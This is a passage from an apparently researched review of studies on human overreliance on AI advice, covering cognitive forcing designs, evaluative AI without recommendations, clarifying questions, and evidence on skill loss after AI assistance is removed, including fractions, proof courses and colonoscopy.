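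In Shaw and Nave's second study, a limit of 30 seconds per question made it harder for people to think through their answers, so under this account we might expect them to rely on the chatbot more. They opened it on 50% of questions with the limit and 54% without, and followed about the same share of its wrong answers (72% and 75%). But using the chatbot also takes time, so the limit made both options harder, and the result doesn't settle whether the account is right.

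A better test would give people the same questions and chatbot, let them learn beforehand that it is wrong half the time, and vary only the payment. If they had simply been too trusting, most of the uncritical acceptance should disappear once they knew the error rate, and higher pay should reduce it further. If they still copied obviously wrong answers when offered a substantial reward, it would be hard to argue that they were weighing the choice. Designers would then need to interrupt the habit of copying, for example by making people answer before they see the chatbot's response.

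## Delaying or withholding the machine's answer

People who copy a machine's answer may never have formed their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think. A hospital might require doctors to use a checklist, pause before making a diagnosis, or first rule out an alternative.

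Buçinca and colleagues believe that people seldom study each explanation a machine gives, and instead follow or ignore the machine based on a general impression of its competence. If they are right, better explanations won't help much, but changing when the answer appears might.

### Answering first, waiting or asking

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. A person who compared its list with the photograph could have noticed that,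 for example, the rice was missing.

The three forcing designs differed in what people had to do before they saw the advice:

- In the first, they chose their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- In the third, they saw nothing from the AI unless they clicked a button to ask for it.

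In two other designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Another group worked without AI. The analysis covers 199 people from Mechanical Turk, who each used two designs, with 12 scored meals per design.

The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove. The last row is a rough calculation from the published averages.

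| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48% but did not significantly change overall accuracy, possibly because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Over 100 meals, people gained an estimated five correct answers when the AI was wrong and lost about four when it was right. The loss is uncertain because it was calculated from rounded figures, but some loss is plausible, since people who are more willing to keep their own answers will also keep more of their wrong ones.

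The results were similar for the whole task, which was to choose both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement. People were right 35% of the time with immediate advice and 33% with forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their accuracy from 3% to 9%, compared with 18% for people who had no AI.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. This is surprising for the design in which people answered first, because people without help identified the right ingredient about half the time on the meals the AI got wrong. If that group's accuracy on those meals was near the 27% average for the forcing designs, many of its members must have given up a correct answer after seeing a wrong suggestion.

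### Who disliked forcing and who gained from it

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was significant.

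The stronger evidence is that people who trusted the AI more and liked the system better were less accurate when the AI was wrong. But someone who trusts an AI will probably follow more of its mistakes under any design, so this correlation may reflect differences between people as much as differences between designs.

The researchers also split participants into halves by need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the whole task from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half. Only the first increase was significant. Accuracy at identifying the ingredient to remove rose significantly in both halves, by 21 points in the higher half and 17 in the lower. People who enjoy effortful thinking may gain more from forcing, but these comparisons don't establish a difference between the two halves.

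People who enjoyed effortful thinking gained the most from forcing, but it also made them trust the AI less and like the system less. Other participants' ratings hardly changed. Perhaps those who enjoyed thinking would have thought about the meals anyway and saw the delay as an obstacle. If an employer let staff switch forcing off, the people it helped most might therefore lose its benefit.

### When forcing raises accuracy

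The accuracy formula shows when the mistakes people avoid outweigh the good advice they reject. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and forcing reduces the acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% and of right advice from 90% to 85%. These are the effects over 100 cases:

| Machine's accuracy | More wrong advice rejected | More right advice rejected | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
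| 60% | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| 75% | 5 | 3.75 | +1.25 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

Forcing makes people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. It raises accuracy if the ratio of the first drop to the second is greater than the odds that the machine is right. Here the ratio is 4 to 1, which equals the odds for a machine that is 80% accurate, so forcing helps with any machine less accurate than that.

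Accuracy may not be the right measure, though. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, forcing is worthwhile even with the 90% accurate machine, because it avoids six units of harm and causes four and a half. But waiting 30 seconds for each of 100 answers takes 50 minutes, which is a long time to spend for one extra correct answer with a 75% accurate machine.

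Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose the 75% accurate machine is 60% accurate on half the cases and 90% on the rest, and its confidence distinguishes the two groups. If forcing changes people's behaviour equally in both, using it only on the harder half yields 2.5 extra correct answers per 100 cases, compared with 1.25 if it is used on every case, and causes half the delay. The benefit depends on how well the machine's confidence predicts its mistakes.

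### Answering first in other settings

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer is the most widely studied of these designs. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) review the evidence in *Towards the New XAI*. People who answer first generally rely less on wrong advice, whereas people who see the AI's answer first work faster, feel more confident and find the AI more useful. One experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders.

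The drawback of delaying the AI's answer is clearer among professionals. In two studies that Le and colleagues cite, radiologists who first read an X-ray alone were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Specialists who have just committed to a diagnosis may stick to it out of confidence and professional pride. In the game-show experiment, ordinary viewers also followed flags less when they appeared after the video rather than before it.

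Raees and Papangelis call the two-step design standard in recent studies. The design is a form of cognitive forcing, so many experiments on explanations apply forcing even to the control group. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* defends this choice for crowdworkers, who have no stake in the task and might otherwise show artificially high overreliance. The choice is reasonable if the aim is to imitate a student who tries a problem before consulting a chatbot.

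### Hints and forcing questions with language models

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 people answered two difficult law-school reasoning questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. After each first answer, they received good or bad advice from GPT-4o and could answer again. One group received guidance that left out the direct answer. This made people better at keeping their own judgement in both tasks when the advice was bad, but they needed significantly more time.

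Two other groups saw either a warning to verify the answer or highlights on words with high model uncertainty. Across the experiment, the additions tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Only the plain warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law-school questions. People also became more confident after choosing incorrectly between their own answer and the model's than after choosing correctly, so their confidence would be a poor signal of when they needed help.

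Cognitive forcing can also mean asking people questions about the machine's work. For *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks. Each task came with a draft from GPT-4o and the plan behind it, a list of the steps the AI proposed to take. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to say how the result would change if a step were different. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

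People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly, but neither differed significantly from the control group after correction for multiple comparisons. The abstract's claim that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than these results support. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so their preferences were again a poor guide to which questions led people to accept fewer faulty drafts.

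A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, is hard to interpret because it contradicts the unadjusted figures on two points. It reports that people gave less accurate feedback when asked questions about assumptions than when asked no questions, and that they did better on the drafts with planted errors. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had mistakenly counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. In that case, the questions about assumptions would have made feedback more accurate than no questions did.

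Unequal dropout is another problem. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in rotation, but only 45 finished in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the control group. If the less patient people gave up, those who remained would have looked more careful even if the questions had no effect.

### Evidence for every option and no recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that cognitive forcing usually delays a recommendation without changing what the machine offers. He imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always announces the right decision and defends it, and Miller argues that cognitive forcing only makes Bluster pause before speaking. Prudence instead asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it.

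He proposes building machines like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. A doctor examining a skin lesion might face seven possible diagnoses, of which the program marks three as plausible. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program lists the evidence for it (such as the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding) and against it (such as itching and an asymmetric shape). She can then do the same for the other diagnoses before she decides.

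Miller bases this on research showing that experts often start with a hunch and look for evidence that would confirm or refute it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A machine that gives evidence only for its own answer does little to help people test their own hypotheses.

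The proposal has limits, some of which Miller acknowledges. People who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and weighing several options takes effort. He therefore recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to think. The program still steers the doctor, because marking three diagnoses as plausible amounts to advising her against the other four.

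### House prices without a recommendation

Le and colleagues ran what they believe was the first controlled comparison of evaluative AI with other designs. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age, location and quality of construction. The model was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

It calculated a weight of evidence for each feature x and each possible price h:

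weight = log [P(x given h) / P(x given any other price)]

For example, suppose 60% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 20% of the others. Good construction is then three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "high". If 10% of high-priced houses and 40% of the others are old, old age has a weight of log ¼, or about −1.4. Together, the two features count slightly against "high". The model predicted the price with the largest total.

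One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about the price it predicted. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence about all three prices and no prediction, as Miller proposes. The first two rows show how often people's answers matched the model's, whether or not they could see its prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all prices |
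|---|---|---|---|
| Matched right predictions | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Matched wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Difference | 8.3 points | 4.5 points | 22.3 points |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

This is one of the more encouraging results for discrimination between a model's right and wrong answers. People who saw the evidence for every price avoided many of the model's mistakes and gave up few of its right answers, in about the same time. The second group, for whom the prediction was just hidden, made less use of the model's right answers and was no better at avoiding its wrong ones, apparently because people found it hard to interpret evidence for a price they couldn't see.

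Comparing the prices may therefore matter more than withholding the recommendation. A fourth group that saw both the prediction and the evidence about every price would have tested this. Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from showing reasons for the runner-up alongside a recommendation, but they gave only reasons in favour of each answer, whereas Le and colleagues also showed the evidence against.

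Le and colleagues measured performance with a Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes; lower scores are better. The group shown all the evidence scored 0.27, significantly better than the group shown the prediction (0.29) and the group shown only the prediction's evidence (0.30). But someone who gave every chosen answer a 50% likelihood would score 0.25, so all three groups were too confident on average.

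Some people may also have recovered the hidden prediction by adding up the evidence, much as readers of hotel reviews could count signed highlights. This works badly when the evidence is misleading. In a separate experiment with 95 people who explained their choices, the right answer for one house was "high", but the evidence favoured "medium" on every feature and counted strongly against "high". Everyone who saw the evidence for all prices chose "medium".

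### A shift in how much evidence people require

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested evaluative AI on word puzzles and found no gain in accuracy. The 290 participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. A control group had no AI, and four groups had help from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. One of these four groups could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation, while the other three saw a recommendation with or without additional material.

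Benk and Miller separated people's ability to recognise a theme from their readiness to say that it was there. They used two measures from signal detection theory, where H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of absent themes she accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve:

- sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)
- criterion = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Someone who accepts 60% of real themes and 10% of absent ones has a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.5. If she starts accepting 69% and 15%, her sensitivity stays the same but her criterion falls to about 0.3. She now says yes on weaker evidence but is no better at the puzzles.

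Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. All three kinds of recommendation lowered the criterion, by 0.19 to 0.34, while evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significantly different from having no AI. People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias and that evidence alone preserves people's own standards. Whether the recommendations' effect counts as a bias depends on what one considers a good standard. Without AI, people had a criterion of about 1.2, so they were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. If themes were present half the time and a miss was as bad as a false alarm, the ideal criterion would be zero, and the recommendations would have moved people closer to it. The same shift would be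 more worrying in a criminal investigation, where a false match could harm an innocent person.

The second part is uncertain because the margin of error for evidence alone is about 0.12 either way, so the true effect could be zero or as large as that of a plain recommendation. Evaluative AI improved discrimination in one experiment but not clearly in the other, and the tasks were too different to tell why. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues can't show the effect of evidence alone, because all participants also saw the program's verdict.

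### Assistants that ask questions before they answer

Chatbots also increasingly delay their answers to ask users what they want. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether these clarifying questions affect how carefully people check the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half received an answer immediately.

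Each decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement. For instance, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it herself, then recommend a lock that suited her preference but would take two weeks to arrive. Two of the three answers each person received contained one mistake of this kind, which they could find by comparing the answer with the requirements on the screen.

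| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Mistake named in a written request | 38% | 30% |

People who answered questions accepted more of the assistant's answers, with similar increases for correct and faulty ones. They felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but did not trust the assistant significantly more. The difference in how often the two groups named the mistakes could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

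People who answered questions named only 23% of the mistakes in the parts that the questions covered. They named 37% of the mistakes in the other parts, about the same as people who answered no questions. Once people had discussed a part, they seem to have felt that it was settled.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers fitted these users' preferences better and the users requested fewer changes based on taste. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people checked less because the assistant had asked them something or because the answer matched what they had said. To help separate these explanations, a further group could state their preferences in advance and receive the same personalised answers without the assistant asking any questions.

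Like cognitive forcing, clarifying questions require effort before the answer appears, but the user spends that effort saying what she wants. This gives her no independent view of whether the lock will arrive on time. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a question after the answer that asks the user to compare the proposed schedule with her requirements. They did not test this, and it would use up some of the time that the clarifying questions had saved.

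## How well people judge after the assistance is removed

A moderator can match the program's accuracy by copying it, so her score with help doesn't measure how well she can judge alone. To find that out, researchers have to take the program away and give her new reviews to judge.

These studies also need a control group that did the same work without help, because people often improve at an unfamiliar task by practising it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could ask an AI for help. People who never asked for help placed 90% more objects correctly per minute at the end than at the start. Without this comparison, a 50% improvement among the AI's users would have looked like evidence that the AI had improved their skills.

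People's performance with the AI's help also poorly predicted their performance without it. When Wu and colleagues used results from the middle period to predict people's final unaided results, the predictions were too high for those who had used the AI and too low for those who hadn't.

### Explanations with and without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked whether people learn from an AI's explanation, and whether it matters if the AI also recommends an answer. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first question measured what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third, again without help, measured what they had learned.

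The help came from a simulated "Meal Assistant". In Experiment 1, people saw its recommendation and explanation together. In Experiment 2, they gave their own answer before seeing both, as in some cognitive forcing designs. In Experiment 3, they saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it favoured. The experiments had 740 participants, and a replication of Experiment 3 had about 300 more.

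Everyone also answered some questions without the assistant, in two comparison conditions. In one, they found out only whether they had been right. In the other, they also read the explanation after answering.

The table shows average gains as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who went from 50% to 75% right would have a gain of 0.5, because she made half of the possible improvement.

| What the assistant showed | Gain with help | Later gain without help | Later gain after "right or wrong" only | Later gain after reading the explanation as feedback |
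|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Both, after the person's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs helped people while the assistant was available, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to detectable learning. The 0.21 for people who saw both the explanation and the recommendation was close to the 0.19 for people who were told only whether they had been right, so it does not show that the assistance helped them learn. The replication of Experiment 3 gave the same pattern.

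Withholding the recommendation also doesn't seem to have made people less accurate, since the explanation alone helped them at least as much as the explanation with a recommendation. To use the fact about avocados, a person has to find the avocado in one of the pictures and choose that meal herself. This brief step may have been enough to make her think about the fact and remember it. Gajos and Mamykina favour this interpretation, although they inferred how hard people were thinking from how much they learned.

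Answering before seeing the advice did not have the same effect. Perhaps people who had already answered only decided whether to switch, without taking in the reason. If so, answering first can reduce overreliance by making people consult their own knowledge, but it doesn't add to that knowledge.

Gajos and Mamykina tested the explanation alone and the explanation with a recommendation in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is indirect. Most participants in Experiment 1 were unpaid volunteers and most in Experiment 3 were paid, but this difference probably doesn't explain the result, because the replication used only volunteers. The layout might explain it, because some people may have noticed the explanation more when it appeared alone, with green arrows pointing to it. In the other designs, the arrows pointed to the recommended meal.

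The task also suited this kind of help because the explanation nearly revealed the answer, the assistant was always right, and people could reuse a fact about avocados on the next meal that contained one. Le and colleagues got a worse result with house prices, where people who saw the evidence for a prediction but not the prediction itself made less use of the model's right answers. Gajos and Mamykina measured learning within a single session, typically six minutes long, so their results don't show whether anyone remembered the facts the next day.

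People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone (a gain of 0.39, versus 0.26 for the others). The two groups did not differ significantly in the conditions without the assistant.

### Fractions and reading after a chatbot disappears

People who lose access to a chatbot may then do worse than people who never had one. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026).

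In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot for the last three problems. The control group did all 15 alone. Anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution, and people could skip a problem without losing any pay.

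The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, while the control group skipped 11%.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. In the AI group, people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group kept nearly all of its own.

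If every excluded participant had failed all three final problems, the complete control group would have solved about 54% of them and the complete AI group about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the first experiment alone can't establish that the chatbot did harm.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and corrected it in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone did three easy problems before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them or failed the attention check (12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls). The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions to the easy problems and disappeared when the AI group's chatbot did.

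The gap shrank to six points. People who had received AI help solved 71% of the final problems, and the controls, who had not, solved 77%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019), although by a rough calculation the true gap could be from about one to 12 points. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group solved 78% and the controls 85%, so leftover differences in basic ability are unlikely to explain the gap.

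The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admission test. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how one author would respond to the other. The AI group could use the chatbot for five questions and then answered three without it.

| | First fractions experiment | Corrected replication | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
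| Solved after AI help | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved by controls | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped after AI help | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped by controls | 11% | 7% | 1% |

### Missed practice or less effort

Liu and colleagues conclude that AI assistance impairs people's unaided performance, but the control group had more practice. While many people in the AI group were copying answers, the controls worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. In both fraction experiments, one of the final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to one they had already done.

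The lower scores after AI help may therefore mean only that people had missed some practice. The researchers would have needed a third group that spent those minutes on something else to show that the chatbot left people worse off than if they had done nothing. Comparing people's final scores with their own earlier ones can't show this either, because the final problems were harder than the three easy ones.

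Missed practice explains the reading result less well, because few people become noticeably better readers over five questions. Reduced effort is a more likely cause. The AI group skipped 8% of the final questions and the control group 1%, a significant difference (p = 0.008). These figures count answers given in under five seconds as skipped, since that is too little time to read the texts.

In the fraction experiments, a skipped problem counted as wrong, and skipping accounts for about half of the gap in problems solved. But the difference in skipping was not significant in the corrected replication (p = 0.24), so the evidence for reduced persistence is weaker than the evidence for lower scores.

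Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to instant answers start to find ordinary effort slow and unpleasant. That is plausible, but some of these people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool. The control group's sidebar doesn't fully rule this out, because it contained three solutions they had already seen, which were much less valuable than a chatbot that could answer everything.

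### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

After the corrected replication, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
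| *Control group* | *277* | *77%* | *7%* |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the controls, and people who asked for answers did much worse. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the kind of help they got may not explain the difference. Someone who wants to finish quickly is likely to ask for answers and also to skip problems later.

The people who chose not to use the chatbot practised alone, just like the control group, yet the share of final problems they solved was 12 percentage points higher. The difference must come mainly from who they were, which shows how much the choice to use the chatbot or not can affect the comparison. The groups had not differed significantly on the three easy problems, but such a short test can't measure ability or motivation very precisely.

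*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school students, provides better evidence that the form of help matters. According to Liu and colleagues, students in the experiment who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and a version that tutored them step by step partly reduced the harm. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) add, in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, that the unrestricted chatbot improved students' performance while they could use it. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would therefore have thought the chatbot was helping them learn.

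### Proofs, programming and logic puzzles

Chen and colleagues studied 153 undergraduates taking a course on mathematical proofs. They randomly chose 75 to receive two AI tools after the first midterm exam, and gave the tools to the rest after the second. One tool was a chatbot instructed not to give complete proofs, although students could keep asking it for more steps. The other commented on proofs students had already written.

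Students with early access to the AI tools scored 2.6 points higher on homework, after adjustment for their earlier homework. They had no detectable advantage on the next exam, which everyone took without AI, averaging 70.0 compared with 71.5 for the other students. After adjustment for first-exam scores, they scored an estimated 2.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher. A benefit of even one point is therefore unlikely, but the tools could have done no harm or lowered scores by several points.

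The course restricted outside help only in exams, so students without early access could use other AI for their homework. The experiment therefore compares these two tools with whatever students would have used otherwise, and may understate the difference between having AI and having none.

Once everyone had both tools, students who used the chatbot more did worse on the next exam. Each additional 100 messages was associated with a score about 3 points lower, after adjustment for the previous exam and students' confidence in their ability. Use of the feedback tool showed no such association. This evidence doesn't support Chen and colleagues' recommendation against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. Less confident students sent more messages, and struggling students may have both asked for more help and done worse. The researchers accept that they have not shown that the two tools had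 different effects.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Shen and Tamkin, found similar drawbacks in programming. According to Wu and colleagues, it showed that AI help can weaken people's understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, though some ways of using the AI preserved learning. Liu and colleagues describe the sample as small. In another programming experiment, cited by Chen and colleagues, Bassner and colleagues (2026) compared unrestricted ChatGPT, an AI tutor that gave hints, and no AI during a 90-minute exercise. Both kinds of AI raised scores on the exercise, but neither significantly increased learning.

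In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants had to put six objects in the right order using five clues. A correct solution earned one point. During the middle 20 minutes, people with access to the AI could ask it to reveal the position of one object. The experiment varied the deduction for this help, which was either 0.1 or 0.18 points. The analysis covers 124 people.

| | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
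|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Improvement, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Time per puzzle afterwards | 92 s | 87 s | 112 s |

People who had cheap AI help improved less than those without AI, but the difference was significant only at a lenient threshold (one-sided p < 0.10). Accuracy in the final phase was about the same in all three groups. The clearest sign of harm was that the group with cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without AI (p = 0.01). About 40% of the people with access to AI never asked for help, which would have diluted any effect.

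Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of the middle period working alone. Taking into account how often they asked for help did not make improvement easier to predict. This fits the idea that people can use AI and still learn if they try the problem first. But the researchers did not assign how long people worked alone, and those who found the puzzles hard may have asked for help sooner.

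### Colonoscopy before and after AI

AI assistance may keep students and crowdworkers from acquiring a skill, and it could also erode skills that experienced professionals already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such tools raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

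Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors used to AI assistance performed colonoscopies on days without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021, and from then on it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The main comparison covers 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in roughly the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at 0.06.

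This was an observational study, so the AI may not have caused the fall in detection rates. The date of each examination determined whether the doctor had AI, but nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to start using it. The study also didn't compare these centres with similar ones without AI over the same winter.

The patients had changed too. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Even after adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower once AI was introduced. But the analysis could not fully account for differences in why patients were examined, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

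*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists other trends over time and seasonal variation among the possible explanations. Workload is another possible explanation. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) published a reaction from Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who noted that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Tired or rushed doctors may miss more adenomas whether or not they have been using AI.

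A later Norwegian study found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
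| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss in Poland may therefore have been an effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking polyps. Doctors used to waiting for a mark may search less actively on days without AI, and may search actively again once they stop using it for good.

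The Norwegian results also have other possible explanations. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last-period examinations came an average of 17 months after their first-period ones, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. This study had no control group either.

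### Temporary and lasting effects

A person may do worse without AI because she missed practice, has become less willing to make an effort, or has lost an ability she once had. Someone who missed practice would need more of it, and the unwillingness might pass by the next morning, but lost ability could leave a hospital without doctors who can work when the system fails.

The randomised experiments give good evidence that people learn less when an AI does the work for them, at least if they would otherwise have practised. There is also some evidence that people give up more easily right after the AI is removed. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the chatbot, and say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days, or build up with daily use.

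People may never make up some of the learning they miss while using AI. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting deficits. Failing to learn a skill is different from losing an established one, and Ke and colleagues (2026), writing about medical education, call it "never-skilling". This is the more relevant danger for a trainee moderator who starts her job with the program already in place.

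None of these studies has shown a lasting loss of established skill. The Polish study suggests that experienced doctors found fewer adenomas without AI while they were still using it on other days, but it did not follow them after the AI was removed. The Norwegian study did follow doctors afterwards and detected no loss, though it was too small to rule out a modest one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

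### Solving problems and judging advice

Most of these experiments tested problem-solving, which differs from judging hotel reviews. Most adults learned fractions at school and can check their working when they practise. Untrained people judge hotel reviews at about the level of chance, so they have almost no skill to lose, and practice would probably teach them little unless someone told them which reviews were fake. The important question for them is whether working with the program improves their ability to spot fakes. Lai and Tan did not test this, and the later tutorial experiments tested unaided judgement only after lessons designed to teach that skill.

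An unaided test also can't show whether someone would reject wrong advice. The Meal Assistant and the puzzle AI were always right, and the chatbot in the fraction experiments had the solutions, so participants saw little or no wrong advice.

The proof course was an exception. Chen and colleagues print one conversation in which the chatbot gave a student a formula with two terms swapped and invited the student to check whether it worked. The student replied, "Could you do the next step". Checking the formula could have exposed the mistake. Students took the course exams without AI, so the exams could not measure how often students let such mistakes pass.
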